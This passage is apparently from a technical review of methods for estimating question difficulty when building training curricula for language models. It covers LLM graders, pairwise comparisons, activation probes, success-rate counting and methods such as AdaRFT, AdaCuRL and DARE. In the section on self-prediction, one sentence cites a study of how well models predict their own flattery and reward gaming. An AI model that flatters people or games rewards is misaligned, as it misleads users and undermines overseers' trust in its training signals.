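A cheaper remedy is to average several ratings from one model. Li and colleagues asked each model to rate the questions in the role of a weak, an average and a strong student, then averaged these ratings with the one it gave without a role. The mean correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.35. GPT-4.1 rose from 0.44 to 0.51 and GPT-5 from 0.34 to 0.47.

The personas themselves probably contributed little to the improvement. Each one helped on some exams and hurt on others. When the models answered the questions in character, their accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point, and GPT-4.1 scored higher on SAT reading as a weak student (91.5%) than with no persona (88.8%). Li and colleagues conclude that averaging cancels noise in the ratings and that the models did not simulate students. If so, four differently worded prompts with no persona might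 work about as well.

The other remedy is to ask the model which of two questions is harder. In a companion paper, *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) had six open models compare each exam question with about 40 others, showing every pair in both orders. They then used the Bradley–Terry model to place the questions on one scale. It gives each question a score so that the chance that question A is judged harder than question B is 1/(1 + *e*^(B's score − A's score)).

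The comparisons beat the same model's direct ratings in eleven of twelve cases. For Gemma 4 31B, the best of the six, the correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.42 on the licensing exam and from 0.41 to 0.44 on the other. Comparing may be easier because the model needs no fixed idea of what a 3 or a 60 means. Comparisons do take more computation. Most models got about 95% of the benefit from 10 to 15 comparisons per question, but even ten, in both orders, require about ten calls per question instead of one, and each call has two questions to read. More comparisons also don't help when a model judges difficulty poorly. Gemma 3 27B's correlation stayed near 0.06 on the physician assistants' exam however many comparisons it made.

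### What the activations contain

A model may carry more information about difficulty than its written ratings show. Each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as it processes a question. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) fitted weighted sums of these numbers to predict question difficulty for each of 60 models. They chose the weights using part of a set of 500 questions and tested them on the rest.

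The first set came from the AMC, a US mathematics competition for school students, with difficulty calculated from the students' results. The best readout reached a correlation of 0.88, and the worst model's readout reached 0.82. The second set came from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, with difficulty calculated from language models' results. The best readout on this set reached only 0.58.

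Those two figures come from different problems, so the gap might have nothing to do with whose difficulty was predicted. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by predicting human difficulty and the model's own success rate on the same AMC problems. Readouts reached 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate. The lowest figures are for GPT-OSS-20B and may partly reflect noise, since its success rates are based on only five attempts per problem. The two Qwen models had 50 attempts per problem and still reached no higher than 0.64.

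The readouts that reached 0.88 learned from hundreds of questions with the human difficulty attached, while the graders, including GPT-4.1 at 0.44, got none. The gap therefore isn't good evidence that models encode what people find hard but can't express it. The wording of the AMC problems also seems to reveal a lot about their difficulty. Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted a simple predictor to the words of each problem, using no language model, and it reached 0.72 to 0.74.

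*Representing Visual Evidence for Item Difficulty Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison, using models trained on 580 school mathematics questions with measured difficulty. Predictions from Llama-3.1-8B's activations had a correlation of 0.79 with measured difficulty on new questions, compared with 0.34 when the same model was trained to write the difficulty as a number. The gap was much smaller for a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B (0.79 against 0.70), so its size depends on the model and how it was trained. Still, some information seems to be lost between the activations and the written number.

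### What happens during reinforcement learning

Lugoloobi and Russell also tracked both readouts while they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with a version of GRPO. Its accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. They saved the model after every step and fitted new readouts each time. The readout of human difficulty held steady or improved, while the readout of model-derived difficulty got worse in most of the early and middle layers, by up to half.

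After they removed the general trend over training, steps with a better readout of human difficulty still tended to have higher accuracy, and steps with a better readout of model-derived difficulty still had slightly lower accuracy. This was one run of one small model, and these correlations can't show that either readout affected accuracy.

Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that human labels are the more stable signal, but stable labels aren't necessarily the right ones for choosing training data. The 2026 follow-up warns that human labels may increasingly misdescribe what models find hard. As GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, the correlation between human difficulty and the readout's prediction of difficulty for the model itself fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. The model also wrote longer solutions to problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. A label based on the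 length of a strong model's solution, like the step count that separates Deng and colleagues' first two stages, may therefore reflect how hard a problem is for people more than how hard it is for any model.

### Questions with images

Nearly all of this evidence comes from text-only questions. Li and colleagues removed the SAT reading questions that depend on a figure, and only about a tenth of the medical questions include an image. No published study seems to have compared a leading 2026 multimodal model's difficulty ratings for image questions with people's results.

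The closest evidence is a small test with a weak grader. *Using Vision + Language Models to Predict Item Difficulty* (Khan, 2026) had GPT-4.1-nano predict the share of US adults who would correctly answer each of 154 questions about charts. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.22 when it saw both the chart and the question, 0.28 with the chart alone, and 0.34 with the text alone. If the true shares were spread evenly from 0 to 1, answering 0.5 every time would be off by an average of only 0.25, so even the best result is unimpressive.

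The mathematics questions that Chen and colleagues used were images too, and just over half contained a diagram or other visual element. Their predictors reached correlations of up to 0.79, but unlike an ordinary grader, they had been trained on measured difficulty. Chen and colleagues also checked whether the best vision-language predictor was using the picture. Its correlation dropped from 0.79 to 0.68 with a blank image, and to 0.11 with the image from another question. Each image showed the whole question, including the text, so these drops don't show how much the diagram itself contributed. There is therefore little evidence either way on whether a grader would notice that people might misread the circle question with its faint 35°.

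### Can a model tell which questions it will fail?

In self-grading, a model's ratings need to reflect what the model itself finds hard, and they might do so even if they don't match what people find hard. Li and colleagues checked whether each model gave higher difficulty ratings to the questions it had answered wrongly. When a randomly chosen question the model had failed was compared with one it had solved, the failed question had the higher rating 56% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 did best, at 67%. The test was somewhat harsh, since the models had seen the correct answers and were rating difficulty for students.

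*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) had models sort groups of four questions by how hard each would be for the model itself, again with the answers supplied. Large models put about 70% of pairs in the right order and small ones about 60%. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others. The test counts a question the model gets wrong as harder than one it gets right, and breaks ties by the length of the responses. A model that gets 88% of questions right will get both questions in a pair right about 77% of the time, so most of its score reflects how well it predicts the length of its responses.

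Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that every model they tested overestimated its chances of success. Most could still separate likely successes from likely failures better than chance, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except among the Claude models.

The most recent evidence, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), covers behaviour more broadly, including flattery and reward gaming as well as capability. Frontier models predicted their own behaviour about as well as smaller models predicted theirs, and the frontier models' predictions fitted the smaller models about equally well. The frontier models seem to have learned how AI assistants behave in general, but little about themselves in particular. If that holds for difficulty too, asking the student which questions it will fail has little advantage over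 asking another model.

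## Is it better to count how often the student succeeds?

A developer who doubts a grader's ratings, or the student's own predictions, can let the student attempt each question and count. If it gets *s* of *n* attempts right, its success rate is *s*/*n*, and a common difficulty score is

difficulty = 100 × (1 − *s*/*n*)

If a student solves the circle question in two of eight attempts, the question's difficulty score is 100 × (1 − 2/8) = 75. The score reflects every cause of failure, including a label too faint for this student to read. But measuring it well takes many attempts, and it describes the student only as it was during those attempts.

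### How many attempts are enough?

The count is a sample, so another eight attempts might give one success or four. The typical size of this error, the standard error, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true success rate:

| Attempts per question | Standard error at *p* = 0.5 | Standard error at *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 40 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 128 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

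Halving the error takes four times as many attempts. With only eight attempts, a question that the student solves half the time has a 29% chance of getting a difficulty of either 25 or less or 75 or more.

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, had a model attempt mathematics questions 128 times each, then checked how closely the success rate in smaller samples of those attempts matched the full rate. Samples of 64 came within 0.05 of the full rate more than 90% of the time, and samples of 40 about 80% of the time. These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy of small samples, because the 64 attempts are half of the 128 they are compared with, and because the average includes questions that the model nearly always or nearly never solves, whose success rates are easier to estimate. For a question with a true rate of 0.5, 64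 new attempts land within 0.05 of it only about 60% of the time.

One way to reduce the number of attempts is to make a few at every question and many at only a sample. In *AdaCuRL*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) made five attempts at each of about 100,000 mathematics questions with images. They sorted the questions into three bins (0–1, 2–3 and 4–5 correct), sampled 10,000 from the bins, and made 100 attempts at each of those. This takes about 1.5 million attempts, compared with 10 million for 100 attempts at every question.

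The bins assigned from five attempts agreed with the success rates from 100 attempts for 72%, 53% and 64% of their questions. Chance explains much of the disagreement, since a question with a true success rate of exactly 0.5 lands in the middle bin only 62.5% of the time. Five attempts per question can give a sample a sensible mix of difficulties, but they are too few to label any single question reliably.

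### Ratings and success rates in the same curriculum

Shi and colleagues' training method, AdaRFT, works with any difficulty score, so they could train a student with both kinds of label. They measured success rates by having Qwen 2.5 Math 7B attempt each question 128 times. They chose a model of middling ability because a very strong or very weak one would give most questions similar success rates.

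For the ratings, the team gave GPT-4o a scale from Art of Problem Solving, an online mathematics community. Level 1 covers the easiest school contest questions, and level 10 covers problems generally too long or hard even for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The prompt included sample problems from across the scale. More than 95% of GPT-4o's ratings fell between 1 and 5, so they cut the scale off at 5.

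The ratings had a Pearson correlation of −0.32 with Qwen's success rates. Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and it is negative here because questions rated harder tended to have lower success rates. Squaring it gives 0.10, so the ratings account for about a tenth of the variation in success rates. With 128 attempts, sampling error is too small to explain such a weak correlation.

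Human difficulty labels tracked the model's success rate about as weakly as GPT-4o's ratings did. On MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems with levels from 1 to 5, the correlation between level and success rate was −0.34. The model succeeded on 86.0% of attempts at level 1 and 52.7% at level 5. On these figures, GPT-4o's ratings are a weak proxy for success rates, though Shi and colleagues call them a practical one.

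AdaRFT uses the scores to follow a moving target. At each step, a program picks the 1,024 questions whose difficulty is closest to a target *T*, and the student attempts them. The target then changes according to the average reward, which is the share of correct answers:

new *T* = *T* + 50 × tanh(2 × (average reward − 0.5))

The tanh function is nearly a straight line around zero and levels off at −1 and 1, which prevents very large jumps. The program also keeps the target within the range of scores in the data.

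Suppose the target is 30 and the student gets 70% of the batch right. Then 2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.4, tanh(0.4) is about 0.38, and the target rises by 19 to 49. If the student gets only 40% of the next batch right, the target falls by about 10, to 39. The target doesn't change when the student gets half the questions right, which is roughly where reinforcement learning gets the most training signal.

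This method can work with labels that are too inaccurate for a filter. The scores only have to put the questions in roughly the right order, because the student's results determine where in that order it trains. A grader that rates every question too easy, as several did on the exam questions, would do little harm if it still ranked them roughly correctly.

Shi and colleagues compared the labels using one student, Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B, and one set of 10,000 mostly hard questions. For GPT-4o's ratings, they reduced the 50 in the formula to 2.5 to suit the shorter scale. The curriculum based on success rates produced the most accurate student, and the GPT-4o curriculum came second. Both beat ordinary training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method related to GRPO that compares each reward with a prediction from a second model. They published this comparison as training curves,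 without a final score for the GPT-4o version, so it is better evidence for the ranking than for the size of the gap.

### How solid is the gain?

There are more results for the success-rate version. Shi and colleagues trained two students on three mixes of questions and compared AdaRFT with three alternatives. One was ordinary PPO. Another was PPO on a filtered set, without the questions that the student solved in at most 10% or at least 90% of 40 attempts. The third was a fixed schedule that raised the difficulty at a steady rate. The scores are average accuracies (%) on six mathematics tests after 100 steps:

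| Student | Mix of questions | Ordinary | Filtered | Fixed schedule | AdaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | Mostly hard | 37.4 | 37.2 | 37.2 | 40.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | Even | 37.2 | 37.9 | 37.3 | 41.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | Mostly easy | 38.5 | 38.2 | 38.1 | 39.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Mostly hard | 44.2 | 45.4 | 45.5 | 46.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Even | 44.7 | 44.6 | 44.3 | 46.9 |
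| Qwen 2.5 7B | Mostly easy | 45.1 | 45.0 | 43.5 | 45.9 |

The filter and the fixed schedule also used success rates, and the filter's came from the student's own attempts, but neither method reliably beat ordinary training. Counting successes therefore doesn't guarantee a better student, and most of AdaRFT's advantage seems to come from adjusting the difficulty as the student learns.

Even that advantage is uncertain. Each score comes from a single training run, and Shi and colleagues describe the accuracy gains as trends without statistical significance. More than half of AdaRFT's average lead over ordinary training comes from one test, AMC 23, which has only 40 problems.

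The labels also took a lot of computation. Making 128 attempts at each of 10,000 questions takes 1.28 million attempts, while a 100-step PPO run takes about 102,000. On the mostly hard set, the smaller student needed 43 extra steps of ordinary training to match what AdaRFT had reached by step 60. Those steps use about 44,000 attempts, so by this count the labels would have to be used in about 29 such runs to save as many attempts as they took to make. The comparison is rough, because a training step also includes updating the student, and the model that made the labelling attempts was larger than this student.

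Shi and colleagues leave labelling out of their efficiency table. They say that anyone planning a single run should count it, but that developers can reuse the labels for other students and settings. GPT-4o needs only one call per question, or 10,000 in all, so its labels may well be better value for a single run, even though they are less accurate.

### Does it matter who makes the attempts?

In the AdaRFT experiments, the difficulty labels behind the curriculum came from attempts by Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, and the questions it solved easily were not always easy for the two students being trained. In one run, Shi and colleagues trained one of the students, Qwen 2.5 7B, only on questions with a difficulty of 15 or less, which the labelling model had solved at least 85% of the time. The student's average reward on these questions was between 0.4 and 0.6 early in training, so by its own success rate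 they were close to the ideal difficulty.

The AdaCuRL experiments tested the choice of solver directly. The student was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and the scores are averages over five tests of mathematical and logical reasoning with images:

| Basis of the curriculum | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 attempts per question by the student | 43.8% |
| 100 attempts per question by a stronger 7B model | 43.6% |
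| Five attempts per question by the student | 42.8% |
| No curriculum (ordinary GRPO) | 40.6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that their method needs careful measurements of the student itself, but their results support the need for care more strongly than the need to measure the student. Reducing the number of attempts from 100 to five lowered the score by a full point, while switching to another model's attempts lowered it by 0.2 points. The other model's labels also gave better results on two of the five tests. A good measurement of a similar model may therefore be more useful than a rough measurement of the student. This probably wouldn't hold for a leading 2026 model, which would solve nearly all of these questions every time.

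The table also can't show how much of the gain over ordinary GRPO comes from the labels, because AdaCuRL changes other parts of training. When Li and colleagues replaced its adaptive schedule with a fixed one from easy to hard, the student averaged only 41.2%.

### How quickly do the labels go out of date?

A success rate starts to go stale as soon as training begins. After one round of AdaCuRL, Li and colleagues repeated the five-attempt test on about 77,000 questions from five of their datasets:

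| Correct answers out of five | Share of questions before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 42% | 31% |
| 2 or 3 | 37% | 33% |
| 4 or 5 | 22% | 36% |

If training makes every question easier by a similar amount, their order of difficulty stays the same, and a moving target like AdaRFT's can make up for the shift. A filter with fixed cut-offs can't adjust, so it would keep more and more questions that the student has already mastered. If the student improves much faster at algebra than at reading diagrams, the order becomes wrong. Shi and colleagues keep their scores fixed throughout training because they consider an olympiad problem inherently harder than a school exercise. That is reasonable for such large differences, but less so for two questions of similar difficulty that test different skills.

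In *DARE*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured the decay by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO and checking difficulty estimates from several methods against new attempts by the current student. The errors of all the existing methods began to grow after about 40 steps.

The team also tested each method on 200 questions that they had held back. The table gives the average distance between 0.5 and the student's actual success rate on questions that each method put at about 0.5:

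| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.37 |
| The student's own rating | 0.37 |
| Earlier attempts, uncorrected | 0.30 |
| Running tally that discounts older attempts | 0.28 |
| Prediction from similar questions | 0.28 |
| DARE | 0.19 |
| New attempts by the current student | 0.17 |

Much of the 0.17 is sampling noise. When the true success rate on a question is exactly 0.5, an estimate from eight attempts is off by 0.14 on average. The team got the student's own rating by asking it to state its chance of success in a short reply, and the answers were hardly better than random choice. That fits the earlier evidence that models predict their own limits poorly. The comparison didn't include ratings from a stronger grader.

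Better difficulty estimates barely changed the student's final accuracy. Zhou and colleagues used each method to choose training questions, then tested the student on 500 mathematics questions. It scored 67.4% with random choice, 67.9% with uncorrected earlier attempts, and 69.8% with either DARE's estimates or the student's own nearly useless ratings. Each score has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the differences are too small to distinguish from chance. The student tended to reach its final accuracy in fewer steps with the more accurate methods. Zhou and colleagues conclude that choosing questions by difficulty mainly speeds up training and adds little to final accuracy.

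### Keeping the labels current

The most direct remedy is to measure again. In a variant of AdaCuRL, Li and colleagues regraded the questions after the first round of training, dropped those that the student now solved more than 80% of the time, and trained the student again. The average score rose from 43.8% to 45.2% for the 3B student and from 49.9% to 50.9% for a 7B student. The second round also gave the students more training, so the gains can't all be attributed to regrading.

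Reinforcement learning produces new attempts anyway, so developers can use them to update the labels with almost no extra computation. *ADCL*, one of the methods that *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) reviews, re-estimates difficulty at intervals, while *VADE* (2025) updates an estimate for each example as a multimodal student trains.

*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* probably describes the most elaborate published scheme for images. The scheme starts with the tiers based on several models' success rates and human experts' labels. During training, each new group of attempts also gets a tier, which the team merges with the original label. The program can then change the share of questions it draws from each tier at every iteration.

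The GLM team also has a safeguard against labels that are still wrong. If 60% of the groups in the last iteration were all right or all wrong, the target is to generate 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times as many groups as needed. The program then keeps the groups that are split most evenly between right and wrong answers. A running average of this multiplier smooths out sudden changes. The method works whatever the source of the labels, but it uses compute on attempts the student never learns from. The team reports that its curriculum as a whole speeds up improvement, so it is unclear how much the human labels contribute.

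Updating from training attempts has a blind spot, because a question gets a new label only when the program selects it. If the student fails a question early on and the program sets it aside as too hard, the label may never change. DARE addresses this by reinterpreting old attempts. It stores each attempt along with the probability that the student gave to that exact text at the time. Later, the current student calculates its own probability for the same text, which is much cheaper than writing a new solution. The attempt's weight, *w*, is the new probability divided by the old one, and the updated difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

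difficulty = (sum of *w* for the wrong attempts) / (sum of *w* for all attempts)

Suppose the student once got the circle question right in four of eight attempts, and is now twice as likely to write each of the four correct solutions and half as likely to write each of the wrong ones. The correct attempts now have a total weight of 4 × 2 = 8 and the wrong ones 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the difficulty falls from 0.5 to 2/10 = 0.2 without any new attempts.

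The method becomes unreliable when the student has changed a lot. A solution's probability is the product of the probabilities of hundreds of tokens, so small changes in those probabilities can compound into enormous weights, and one old attempt may outweigh all the others. DARE therefore limits each weight to between about 1/55 and 55. If the weighted attempts carry less information than three equally weighted ones would, it uses a prediction from similar questions instead. In the held-out test, this happened for about 11% of the questions with stored attempts.

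Adding this estimator to ordinary GRPO raised the 1.5B student's average over five tests from 45.2% to 47.0%. The complete DARE system reached 50.8%, but it also rewards short answers to easy questions and gives the student extra attempts and hints on hard ones. Zhou and colleagues report larger gains for a 7B student, but the baseline scores they list for it match the 1.5B student's on all four tests. This looks like a mistake, so those gains are hard to trust.

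### What happens with image questions?

Chen and colleagues, who filtered Geometry3K and a set of school questions by success rate, also tested what each level of difficulty contributes. Their labels were unusually precise. They pooled ten batches of between 6 and 96 attempts by the untrained student, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which comes to 360 attempts per question if the batches were separate. They then trained the student on different tiers and averaged its scores over five image tests:

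| Training questions | Number | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 1,000 | 58.1% |
| Middling | about 2,000 | 59.4% |
| Hard but solvable | about 600 | 57.8% |
| Middling, then hard | about 2,600 | 60.0% |
| Hard, then middling | about 2,600 | 58.8% |

The ranking is what the theory predicts, but the tiers differ in size, and the middling one is the largest. Chen and colleagues kept the number of training steps equal across the three single tiers, so the student saw each hard question more than three times as often as each middling one. Without a random set of 2,000 questions for comparison, we can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of variety. The last two rows are a fairer test because they use the same questions in opposite orders, and starting with the middling ones was better by 1.2 points. Other training choices mattered nearly as much. Ten variants of the second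 stage, which differed in how they scaled the credits and whether the prompt mentioned difficulty, ranged from 59.0% to 60.0%.

In half of those variants, the student's prompt included a hint that the question was hard, along with its measured success rate. The hint made almost no difference on average across the five pairs (59.5% without it and 59.6% with it).

AdaCuRL compares training sets of equal size. Li and colleagues trained the 3B student on 10,000 questions from the easiest bin, the hardest bin or all three bins, and it averaged 41.6%, 41.2% and 43.8% respectively on the mathematical tests. This is better evidence that a range of difficulties helps, at least with a curriculum that brings in harder questions as the student improves.

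None of these experiments separates questions that are hard because of what the student must see in the image from those that are hard to work out. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* points out that developers of multimodal training tasks often grade difficulty by the size of the task, and that there is little systematic work on difficulties specific to images. Success rates don't distinguish the two kinds of difficulty either. If the student always fails both versions of the circle question, the one with the faint label and the one with the longer solution, both get a difficulty of 100, and a curriculum based on that score would postpone both.

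## Do simple rules or random choice work as well?

Rule-based labels cost almost nothing and random choice needs no labels, so a grader is worth paying for only if it beats both. The evidence is mixed, and random choice does better than one might expect.

### What each rule captures

| Rule | What it mostly captures | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the question | How much the student has to read and keep track of | "Is 2⁶⁷ − 1 prime?" is short but hard to answer by hand |
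| Number of steps or operands | How many chances there are to slip | A single step may need an unusual idea |
| Source or contest level | How hard the setters meant the question to be | Hard contests often open with an easy question |
| Answer format | How likely a guess is to be right | A yes-or-no question can be about a subtle proof |

Of the simple rules, counting steps or operands has the clearest justification. Operands are the numbers in a calculation, so 3 + 8 × 2 − 5 has four. If a student model gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it solves a five-step question 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time and a twenty-step question only 36% of the time. This calculation doesn't hold when one step is much harder than the rest.

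Contest levels need no new labeling because the problem setters have already assigned them. But they describe difficulty for people, which was only weakly related to a model's success rate on the MATH problems.

The circle question counts as easy under the first three rules because its text is short, it needs one theorem and it could come from any school textbook. None of the rules accounts for the faint 35° in the diagram. If a program draws the diagrams, it could also record each label's height in pixels, which would give a rule-based measure of how hard the image is to read.

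### From yes-or-no to open answers

In *Boosting the Generalization and Reasoning of Vision Language Models*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2025) built a curriculum called Curr-ReFT based only on answer format, because they considered the difficulty of individual examples too ambiguous. The student model trains first on yes-or-no questions, then multiple-choice questions, then questions with open answers. When a multiple-choice question has several correct options, the student earns a reward of 0.2 for choosing some but not all of them and no wrong ones.

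The format changes how often reinforcement learning gets a usable signal. Suppose a student knows the answer in 10% of its attempts and guesses in the rest:

| Format | Success rate | Chance that all eight attempts agree | Share of correct answers that are guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 55% | 1% | 82% |
| Four options | 32.5% | 4% | 69% |
| Open answer | 10% | 43% | about 0% |

On yes-or-no questions, the student almost always gets an update, but most of the rewarded attempts are lucky guesses. The GLM team therefore removed multiple-choice options rather than starting with the easier formats.

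Deng, Zou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to locate objects, classify images and solve mathematics questions with diagrams. They tested it on each task with familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data. The curriculum beat ordinary reinforcement learning on all six tests, by 1.9 to 4.3 points. On unfamiliar mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 74.1% to 78.4%.

It is unclear whether the ordinary run used the same three formats in mixed order. If it used only open answers, the gain could come from the extra variety rather than the order. The untrained student's mathematics score also differs between two of the paper's tables (47.8% and 71.3%), although the trained models' scores match. Answer format may well be a useful rule, but this experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

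### Hiding the image until the model fails

Another option is to damage the image and see how soon the model fails. This takes many attempts, but no grader has to give an opinion. In *Revisiting the Data Sampling in Multimodal Post-training from a Difficulty-Distinguish View*, Qi, Zou and colleagues (2025) hid a random 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of each image's pixels. The model answered the question ten times at each level, with different pixels hidden each time. The label depends on the first level at which its success rate fell below 10%, which with ten attempts means no correct answers:

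| First level with no correct answers | Label |
|---|---|
| 0% (the intact image) | Unsolved |
| 10% to 40% | Hard |
| 50% or 60% | Medium |
| 70% or more, or never | Easy |

This measure could separate the two versions of the circle question. Random masking would probably make a tiny, faint label unreadable well before a large, clear one, so the model would fail sooner on the version with the faint label. But the measure reflects how much the answer depends on fine detail in the image, so a long proof with a bold diagram could be rated easy if the model can solve it.

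Guessing also distorts the labels. A model that guesses independently at a yes-or-no question ten times will get every answer wrong only about once in 1,000 cases, so the question would nearly always be labelled easy, even if nobody could answer it without the image.

Another problem is that questions the model can't solve get no difficulty label. Of 27,133 visual reasoning questions, the model failed to solve 72%. Only 2,679 were medium or hard, the levels Qi and colleagues wanted to train on.

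They also tried measuring difficulty by attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the next token. A question counts as hard if the model answers correctly and its attention is split fairly evenly between image and text, on the theory that the model needed both. It counts as easy if nearly all the attention goes to one of them.

The team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on the medium and hard questions under each measure, and on random sets of the same size. It then ran six tests. One of them, MM-Vet, is too noisy to help, since the four students trained on random questions scored anywhere from 43.6 to 53.3 on it. Averaging the other five tests gives:

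| Training data | Measure | Medium and hard questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | Masking | 66.7 | 66.3 |
| Visual perception | Masking | 66.4 | 66.4 |
| Visual reasoning | Attention | 66.4 | 66.9 |
| Visual perception | Attention | 66.2 | 66.2 |

The average difference over the four comparisons is almost exactly zero. Qi and colleagues still conclude that their measures are superior, mainly because reinforcement learning on the selected questions beat training that began with supervised fine-tuning. But the same reinforcement learning on random questions also beat most of those runs.

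They also point to a student trained on all the visual reasoning questions, which scored only 53.4 on the MathVista test, against 68.3 for one trained on the questions selected by masking. They blame the easy and unsolved questions for diluting the rest. But a student trained only on the unsolved questions scored 67.2, so those questions can't be very harmful in themselves, and something else probably went wrong in the full run.

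### A small classifier against GPT-4o

The largest advantage for simple features comes from programming. *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (Tabib and Deedar, 2025) used 1,825 problems from LeetCode, a practice site that labels each problem Easy, Medium or Hard. GPT-4o labelled 37.75% of them correctly. A small LightGBM classifier, which combines many simple decision trees, reached 86%.

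GPT-4o's result looks even worse when compared with giving every problem the same label. Of the 1,825 problems, 385 are Hard and the other 1,440 are Easy or Medium, so using the more common of those two labels for every problem would get at least 720 right, or 39%. GPT-4o did worst on the Hard problems, calling 321 of them (83%) Easy, 43 Medium and only 21 Hard. Graders on the medical exams also leaned towards easy, but less strongly.

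However, the comparison with the classifier isn't fair. The classifier learned from problems with LeetCode's own labels, while GPT-4o had to work out where LeetCode separates one difficulty level from the next. The team also gave the classifier several numbers that they removed from GPT-4o's version of the problems or reworded so that GPT-4o couldn't easily read them.

One of those numbers was the maximum size of the input. Suppose a problem asks for two numbers in a list that add up to a target. With a list of 100 numbers, a program can quickly check all 4,950 pairs. With 100,000 numbers there are about 5 billion pairs, and the programmer has to find a cleverer method. Without the size limit, even an expert might not know which version of the problem they were rating.

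The classifier also used the acceptance rate, the share of submitted solutions that pass LeetCode's tests. It records how people did on the problem, much like the exam results in the earlier studies. Tabib and Deedar found that input size and acceptance rate were among the features that most influenced the classifier's Hard labels. A new training question has no acceptance rate, so a developer would have to collect people's attempts before using this classifier on it.

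The 86% may also include problems that the classifier had trained on. Tabib and Deedar set some problems aside for testing, but they describe the result as covering all 1,825. A fairer test would give GPT-4o the input limits and a few dozen labelled examples, and withhold the acceptance rate from both GPT-4o and the classifier. The study is good evidence that GPT-4o judged difficulty badly from the text alone, but it only weakly supports the claim that rules work better than graders.

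In a second experiment, GPT-4o wrote 385 new problems based on 21 real Hard ones, under instructions to make them Hard, with large inputs and tight limits. GPT-4o then labeled 384 of them Medium and one Hard. The problems may really have been Medium, since nobody measured how people or models did on them. Either way, the labels are useless for sorting these problems, because nearly all of them are the same.

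### Ratings, answer length and chance in one test

The broadest comparison for supervised fine-tuning is OpenThoughts, a project to build open training data for reasoning models. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Open Thoughts*, tested dozens of ways to choose questions. Each method selected questions for a training set of 31,600 examples, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers, and the team trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the result. The scores below are averages over eight tests in programming, mathematics and science:

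| How the questions were chosen | Code questions | Mathematics questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest, as rated by GPT-4o-mini | 43.0 | 35.5 | 33.5 |
| Longest answer from GPT-4.1-mini | 40.5 | 41.9 | 35.9 |
| Longest answer from GPT-4.1-nano | 42.2 | 39.4 | 35.6 |
| Longest answer from GPT-4o-mini | 40.8 | 6.8 | 34.9 |
| Most like a set of good questions, as scored by GPT-4o-mini | 41.6 | 36.3 | 35.3 |
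| At random | 39.7 | 35.2 | 33.8 |

Choosing questions by directly rating their difficulty worked best for code, but it was no better than random choice for mathematics and science. For those two subjects, choosing the questions with the longest answers worked best. That method still requires a model to answer every candidate question first, which usually takes more computation than rating them.

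The methods that used a language model beat random choice in 13 of 15 results. Methods that needed less compute, which used small word-based classifiers or measured similarity to sample questions, did so in six of 22. Most of those classifiers learned to prefer questions that resembled contest problems, but that resemblance evidently isn't enough to make a question useful.

The best methods beat random choice by 6.7 points in mathematics, 3.3 in code and 2.1 in science. (The paper's text gives 4% for mathematics and 6% for code, which doesn't match its tables.) These gains depend heavily on which random set is used for comparison. Earlier in the project, the team trained students on random questions from what appear to be the same sources, and those students scored 38.1 and 37.6 in mathematics and 41.3 in code. Compared with them, the best method leads by only about 4 points in mathematics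 and 2 in code.

The student trained on the hardest code questions scored 27.7 on the three programming tests, slightly below the 28.6 scored by the student trained on random code questions. Its higher overall score came from the mathematics tests (56.0 against 50.2) and the science tests (46.4 against 40.5). The harder code questions seem to have taught it to reason at greater length without making it better at programming.

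Answer length may explain part of the gain. Every training set had the same number of examples, but hard questions tend to get long answers, so the student model probably trained on more text when the questions were hard. A comparison with equal amounts of text would show whether the hard questions themselves were better.

The 6.8 for mathematics shows the risk of using answer length without looking at the data. The same method and model worked acceptably for code and science. One possible cause is that GPT-4o-mini wrote its longest answers to broken questions, or got stuck repeating itself.

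When the training set already has answers, their length is a purely rule-based label. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) found that fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples with the longest answers beat fine-tuning on examples that ChatGPT had scored highly.

### Choosing the source

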